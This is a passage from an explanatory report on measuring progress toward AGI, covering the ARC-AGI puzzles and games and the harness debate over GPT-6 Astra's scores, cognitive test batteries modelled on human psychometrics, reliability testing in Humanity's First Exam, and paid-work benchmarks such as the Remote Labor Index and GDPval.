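Separate scores would also help researchers compare robots. Adams and colleagues complained that almost every project used a different robot or simulated body, so nobody could repeat or compare the results. A robot that drops the mug may have a bad plan or just a bad gripper. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed separate targets for different abilities: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Language models would have met the language target years ago, but that result would not measure dexterity.

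Forecasters also have to decide whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition leaves out physical work, so a machine could count as AGI even if it couldn't load a dishwasher.

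## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system learns

Developers who know a test's task in advance, such as making coffee or passing a first-year exam, can prepare a system for it. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that the test-taker hasn't seen before, so preparation should help much less.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough data or prior knowledge. A chess program, for example, can play millions of games and learn only a little from each, or its developers can write good openings into it.

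His measure of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, therefore allows for both. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in question, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task requires the system to go beyond what it has already seen. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it received while learning. Suppose two systems learn to play a game equally well. On a made-up scale, the game's generalisation difficulty is 60 and both systems began with priors of 10. The first needed 20 units of experience, so it scores 60/(10 + 20), or 2. The second needed 110, so it scores 60/(10 + 110), or 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent on this game, even though both play it equally well.

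*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes this definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. An experienced doctor, for example, knows a great deal, but the definition does not count that knowledge as intelligence.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. As a practical substitute, he created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Every test-taker gets the same few examples for each puzzle, which limits how much experience they can draw on, and the puzzles are supposed to require only priors that all humans share.

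### Core knowledge and a sample puzzle

Psychologists call these shared priors "core knowledge". The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, lists them in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

- Objects hold together, persist, move and collide.
- Shapes can be symmetrical or rotated, and a space can be inside or outside them.
- Things fall, keep moving and bounce.
- Some objects act with intent and pursue goals.

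The designers avoid letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go", so that schooling and culture matter as little as possible.

In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A simple invented puzzle might go like this:

1. A black grid contains a hollow blue square, three cells wide. In its partner, the middle cell has turned yellow.
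2. Another grid contains a hollow green rectangle, four cells wide and three high, and a green U. In its partner, the two cells inside the rectangle are yellow, but the space inside the U is still black.
3. The new grid contains a lopsided red loop and a hollow red square with one cell missing from its side.

After one pair, the rule could be "fill blue squares" or "fill any black cell that has colour on its left and right". The green rectangle rules out the first. The U rules out the second, because the cells inside it have colour on both sides but stay black. "Fill any space that a line completely encloses" fits all the examples, so the solver should turn the inside of the red loop yellow and leave the broken square unchanged. A person needs only the ideas of an object and of inside and outside to work this out. Memorising thousands of other puzzles gives a program little help unless one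 of them used a similar rule.

### How long each version lasted

| Version | Human testing | First AI scores | High score | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Over 400 testers, who between them solved every task | 0% (language models without reasoning) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 15 months at most |
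| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Ten testers for each game, at least two of whom finished it | 0.1% to 0.5% | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and Fable 5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for language models even as companies made them far larger. GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, while a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations had won a 2020 contest with roughly 20 percent. OpenAI's o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. In December 2024, it scored 75.7 percent within ARC Prize's limit on computing costs and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".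 He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

The jump supports Chollet's view that the puzzles measured an ability that models did not automatically gain by getting larger. But the score counted only correct answers, while his definition measures skill relative to what it took to learn it. One correct grid is also limited evidence of a skill, so *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 to test whether systems can take the rule they inferred from one puzzle and apply it to closely related ones.

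ARC-AGI-2 kept the same format but combined more rules in each puzzle. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) said that systems like o3 had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent, and Poetiq had reached 54 percent with a system that repeatedly refined its answers (ARC Prize, 2025). In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated.

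Some of this progress may have come from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned. A company can have a model invent new ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden ones will be very unfamiliar. ARC Prize saw a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and it correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this does not show that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

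### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, so it has to work them out by experimenting, then use what it learns on later, harder levels. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private. They tried to make all the games different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

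The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level. Squaring the ratio penalises waste. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/20)², or 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets no further, its score is

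(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25 percent.

This is closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers, because each action gives the system some experience. However, the score doesn't include how long the AI thinks between actions or what it learned in training. Two systems with the same score could have needed very different amounts of preparation.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games with the statement "Humans score 100%", it meant that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

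AI models did far worse than that at first. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

### Astra's two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on September 2, 2026, reports that the new model scored 62.7 percent on the private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same games with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

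The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to carry forward, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses the memory-management features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, the adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to win. It now finds that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Astra seems to have kept track through its notes, where it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control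 did and which moves it planned next.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning setting was "none", so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

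### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize justifies the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to win with a minimal interface, without software tailored to it. Identical conditions also make it easier to compare companies.

OpenAI had argued the other side in July, complaining that Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move because the harness used at the time deleted its reasoning and, in long games, its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products and had not developed them for this test.

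Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said it was fair to use general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

His distinction matters because purpose-built harnesses can contain much of the solution. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported near-perfect scores with models that had done badly on their own. Their harness made a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. ARC Prize had already found that a harness that helps on one game may not help on others. A harness from Duke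 University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

For a comparison with humans, the adapter seems fairer. Human testers could remember why they had made their last move, and the standard harness takes that away from the model. For a comparison between companies, neither harness is neutral:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
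|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score. Which model learns new games more efficiently therefore depends on how the models store their memories.

In March, ARC Prize planned to keep harness results off its official leaderboard, but in September it decided to list them alongside its other scores, with clear labels. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch, according to Constantin.

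### The 2026 contest

The foundation also runs an annual contest under stricter conditions. Its 2026 rules required entrants to publish their code and barred internet access during the evaluation, which excluded models such as GPT and Claude that run on their makers' servers.

ARC Prize announced the results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's 24 percent, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent, but nobody claimed that track's Grand Prize.

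High ARC-AGI scores can involve a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system built on an open model, which the team compressed to run on very limited hardware. In each game, the system tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, and Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. By ARC Prize's own standard, part of that score measures the ingenuity of the people who built the system.

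Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Opus 4.5, a far larger model that could write software and discuss almost any subject, had scored about the same a year earlier. Hardly anyone would call the small model generally intelligent, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general intelligence.

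### Whether a moving test can certify AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*.

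A system does not meet this definition if it cannot learn a kind of task that ordinary people learn quickly, however well it does elsewhere. Passing the test proves much less, as with most proposed tests of AGI. All three versions use coloured grids, and Aguilera Briones warns that the series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

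A test that its designers replace whenever a machine passes can never certify that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize replies that it never meant the test to do so. Its technical report called the gap "definitionally a moving target" when the best models still scored below 1 percent, so it did not invent this position to explain Astra's success. The reply is convincing, but it means that once a machine passes one version, the series has little to contribute until the next. Since September, ARC Prize has had no measured gap on the games to cite, and has withheld the AGI label from Astra based on its judgement about what the games leave out.

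However, if ARC-AGI's designers spent years looking for tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and AI does not, and found none, that would be fairly strong evidence of AGI by their definition. Newer versions of the test have lasted less time, which might be an early sign of this, but three versions are too few to tell.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Until now, the designers have kept only tasks that untrained people could solve, but they may not do so for this version. If most people could not solve the new tasks, an AI's failure on them would no longer show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

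## Test batteries modelled on human cognition

The ARC-AGI tests concentrate on one ability, learning unfamiliar tasks. Psychologists usually test people more broadly, with a battery of tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and other abilities. Several research groups have adapted this approach to AI, partly to find out which human abilities a system still lacks.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

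People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are more strongly correlated than scores on others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, but may be no faster than average at comparing rows of digits. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain such correlations. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of about a century of these analyses.

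*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers of abilities. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or not.

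### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in its skill at each. The test leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and groups the rest into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the score. A score of 100 percent means AGI.

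Each domain is split into narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player is told only whether each choice was right and must work out the sorting rule from that.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
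|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 matched well-educated adults in mathematics and writing but scored zero for storing new memories, because its knowledge did not change after training. Developers can partly make up for this by giving the model a long record of past work each time it runs, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

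Google DeepMind's framework judges what a whole system can do, whatever the mechanism, so a model with a good external notebook might do well on memory. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with agent software to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 percent score dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to how close today's models are to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, put a 50 percent chance on a public model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that memory storage needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and that ordinary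 engineering would probably fix the rest.

Unlike definitions that leave the choice of tasks open, the battery fixes its ten domains in advance. Aguilera Briones points out that a company therefore cannot claim success by picking the domains its system is good at. The scoring is looser, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Testers can therefore use the best tests available, and developers cannot pass by memorising one dataset, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

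### Why the average can mislead

The AGI score is an ordinary average, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. A system could score 90 percent even if it could not store any new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, which they compare to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the average.

A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more than an ordinary average does. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 gets 57 percent by the ordinary average and 0 by the geometric mean. If its developers raised memory storage from 0 to 30 percent and changed nothing else, the ordinary average would rise only to 60, but the geometric mean would rise to 54.

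Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise that uses a whole family of averages. For *n* domains with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

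½ ∫ AGIₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24% |

Fourati used a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of the published table. The geometric mean in the middle column should be zero, but it is 16 because a rule replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the 16 would become 8. The coherence score depends much less on that number, and would be about 22 percent for GPT-5 with true zeros and the published domain scores.

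As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. Less than a year later the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 89 percent, but that score alone would not show that AI had reached 89 percent of general intelligence.

The right way to average the scores depends on whether each ability is indispensable. Fourati argues that a system, like an engine, is limited by its worst component. But a person blind from birth might score zero on visual processing, and a geometric mean would then give them zero for general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories is far more disabling, though even people with severe amnesia can often reason and hold a conversation. A formula that treats all ten domains alike can't account for these differences.

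### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid having to choose an average by reporting a profile without a total. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The protocol has three stages:

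1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Testers keep the tasks private, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and they plot the ten percentages side by side.

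Comparing systems with a human sample improves on the AGI score because testers no longer have to judge what a well-educated adult could do. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in every faculty, Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes everything people can do.

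Few people would meet the standard of beating the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in 11 would. A machine could therefore fail the standard while being no more uneven than a typical adult.

The two frameworks also differ on what counts as part of intelligence. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

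The DeepMind paper contains no results for real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### Whether human tests mean the same for machines

Human abilities are correlated, so a person who passes an exam can usually do much that it doesn't test. The main objection to these batteries is that a machine's results may not predict its untested abilities in the same way.

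Some evidence suggests that machines' abilities are correlated too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, so one number per model would capture most of the differences between them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. One of them attributed 65.6 percent of the variation to an "Artificial General Ability" factor.

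These factors may have a simple cause. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, a large new model usually beats a small old one at nearly everything because its developers used more data and computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found a strong correlation between models' abilities and the computing power used in pretraining. Among pupils of the same age, shoe size barely predicts vocabulary. Among models of similar size and age, scores on one benchmark might likewise be a poor guide to scores on another.

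The correlations also vary in strength. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming test and a hard knowledge test correlated at only 0.04, though some comparisons in that analysis included as few as five models. Developers can also deliberately break a correlation by training a model for one test. The tiny model that matched Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2 had been trained for those puzzles and could do hardly anything else.

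Even a very strong general factor would not show that a model has general intelligence. Factor analysis explains differences between systems, so it cannot show that they all lack an ability. If every model scored zero on long-term memory storage, that test would not correlate with any other, and the general factor would look just as strong as before.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that a general factor in models has nothing in common with human *g*. It attributes the machine factor to training data, model design, prompt wording and how models split text into pieces. The paper presents its claim as a theorem, but it lists possible causes without proving that the two factors share none. Its data support a more modest point, that a 50-question test of acquired knowledge could not distinguish between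 eight models because they all got full marks.

A low score can also have a different cause in a machine than in a person. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a description of the pattern in words. The models could often work out the rule but had trouble seeing the shapes, so a test that used only pictures would have underestimated their reasoning.

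Some human tests cannot be given to a model. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), psychologists scored six models on an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used test of its kind. Its human norms assume the complete test, but the psychologists had to drop the parts that require drawing or handling blocks, so they could not calculate a score for processing speed.

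*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that each step from a test score to a practical claim needs its own evidence. If a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant documents, it may be good at legal reasoning in general or only at finding answers in a supplied text. These explanations predict different results when the model has to find the current law itself. Companies had advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of their design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

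The batteries can still be useful. If a test measures something that matters in itself, such as remembering last week's instructions, a failure is informative whether or not it correlates with results on other tests. The objection applies mainly to passes, so testers have to check many more of a machine's abilities directly.

### Humanity's First Exam

Testers also have to check whether a machine that can do a task does it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change names, layout or other details.

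The researchers, who work at Google, asked each model every question six times. They then calculated the probability that the model would get a whole family right if four of its six answers were drawn at random for each of the four versions. All 16 answers must be correct for the family to count as reliable. If a model always gets three versions right but misses the fourth once in six attempts, the family scores 33 percent, because four answers drawn from those six are all correct only a third of the time.

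| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on all 16 attempts. Some drop is inevitable. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each attempt, and independent errors, would be right on all 16 attempts 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

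When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely missed the other three. A battery with only one version of each question could easily miss such a weakness, or make it seem much broader than it is.

Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its reliability rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar form of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution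 to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

People and models found different kinds of questions hard. People were most accurate on visual questions (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76 percent), while the models averaged 83 percent on visual questions and 98 percent on mathematical ones. The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the two categories can be compared, and the models reversed it. This is direct evidence against interpreting a machine's score as if it were a person's. Psychologists often start a test with easy questions and stop after several failures in a row, assuming that harder ones would be pointless. If they tested a model this way, they might stop just before the questions it could answer.

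The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. But they used older models to filter the questions, and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished collecting questions.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three were right. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the leading models on a single try. They also made some familiar mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly or gave them the variants. If a person's errors were independent, someone with 90.8 percent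 accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about a fifth of the time.

Burnell and colleagues treat differences between repeated attempts as noise that makes a score less certain. Kelly's team, which includes Burnell, measures them as a separate weakness. A cognitive profile could include both figures, but a fair comparison with people would require them to take the same tests repeatedly.

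## Tests on paid work

A cognitive test is useful only if its score predicts what a machine can do outside the test. Researchers can skip that prediction by giving the machine real work. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested this in 2005 in an article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. In lecture slides, he put this "employment test" next to the Turing test and listed sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

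Nilsson's test gives the percentage of jobs that machines can do acceptably, instead of a pass or fail. It doesn't require a definition of intelligence, because employers already judge whether people do their jobs acceptably. The test resembles the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, except that machines only have to do the work acceptably, not better than people. A thousand narrow machines could together score highly, so Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn a job by being taught, as a person does.

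The percentage of paid work that a machine can do depends on how testers measure it. Suppose an economy has 600 cleaners earning $30,000, 300 clerks earning $50,000 and 100 programmers earning $130,000, and a machine can do only the programming. It can do 33 percent of the occupations, the work of 10 percent of the workers, or work that earns 28 percent of the wages.

People also disagree about which jobs a test should include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a test of general intelligence needs ordinary jobs too. Tests that run on a computer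 leave out even more because, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, also warns that a new technology often transforms the whole process a job belongs to, so a machine's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to how useful it is. Push buttons replaced lift operators, even though the buttons could not greet passengers or answer questions. Under Nilsson's measure, we would have to say either that the buttons could do the operator's job or that machines never learned to do it.

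### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the closest thing to an employment test for computer work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the website Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, video games and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that they don't end up in AI training data.

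An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three people compare its result with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's work and whether it fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's does. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

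In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. These were mostly cheap and made up 1.2 percent of the total price. Agents did well at making sound effects, logos and simple interactive charts. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of results and missing parts in 36 percent. One agent, for example, delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 18 percent of results had corrupted or unusable files.

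Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. The 2.5 percent figure is therefore far out of date as an estimate of the limit of AI at real work.

The new score may also be closer to the human level than it looks, because a second freelancer would score below 100 percent too. If two people are equally good and judges rate their work as equal in a fraction *t* of cases, each matches or beats the other in ½ + *t*/2 of cases. That is 60 percent if a fifth of the comparisons are ties, and 90 percent if four fifths are.

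The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would agree about 94 percent of the time. If they accepted work at random at Fable 5.2's success rate, they would agree only about half the time, so high agreement would now be much better evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI produced more complex work.

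The index leaves out work that involves talking to a client, belonging to a team or waiting weeks for a result. A tutor or a project manager spends most of the day on such work, so even a perfect score would not be enough to pass Nilsson's test.

### GDPval and longer office work

AI systems score much higher on OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also offers an automated grader for 220 of the tasks. It agreed with the human experts about 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent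 of the time.

At launch, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8 percent. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4. Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so 83 percent is well above parity on these tasks.

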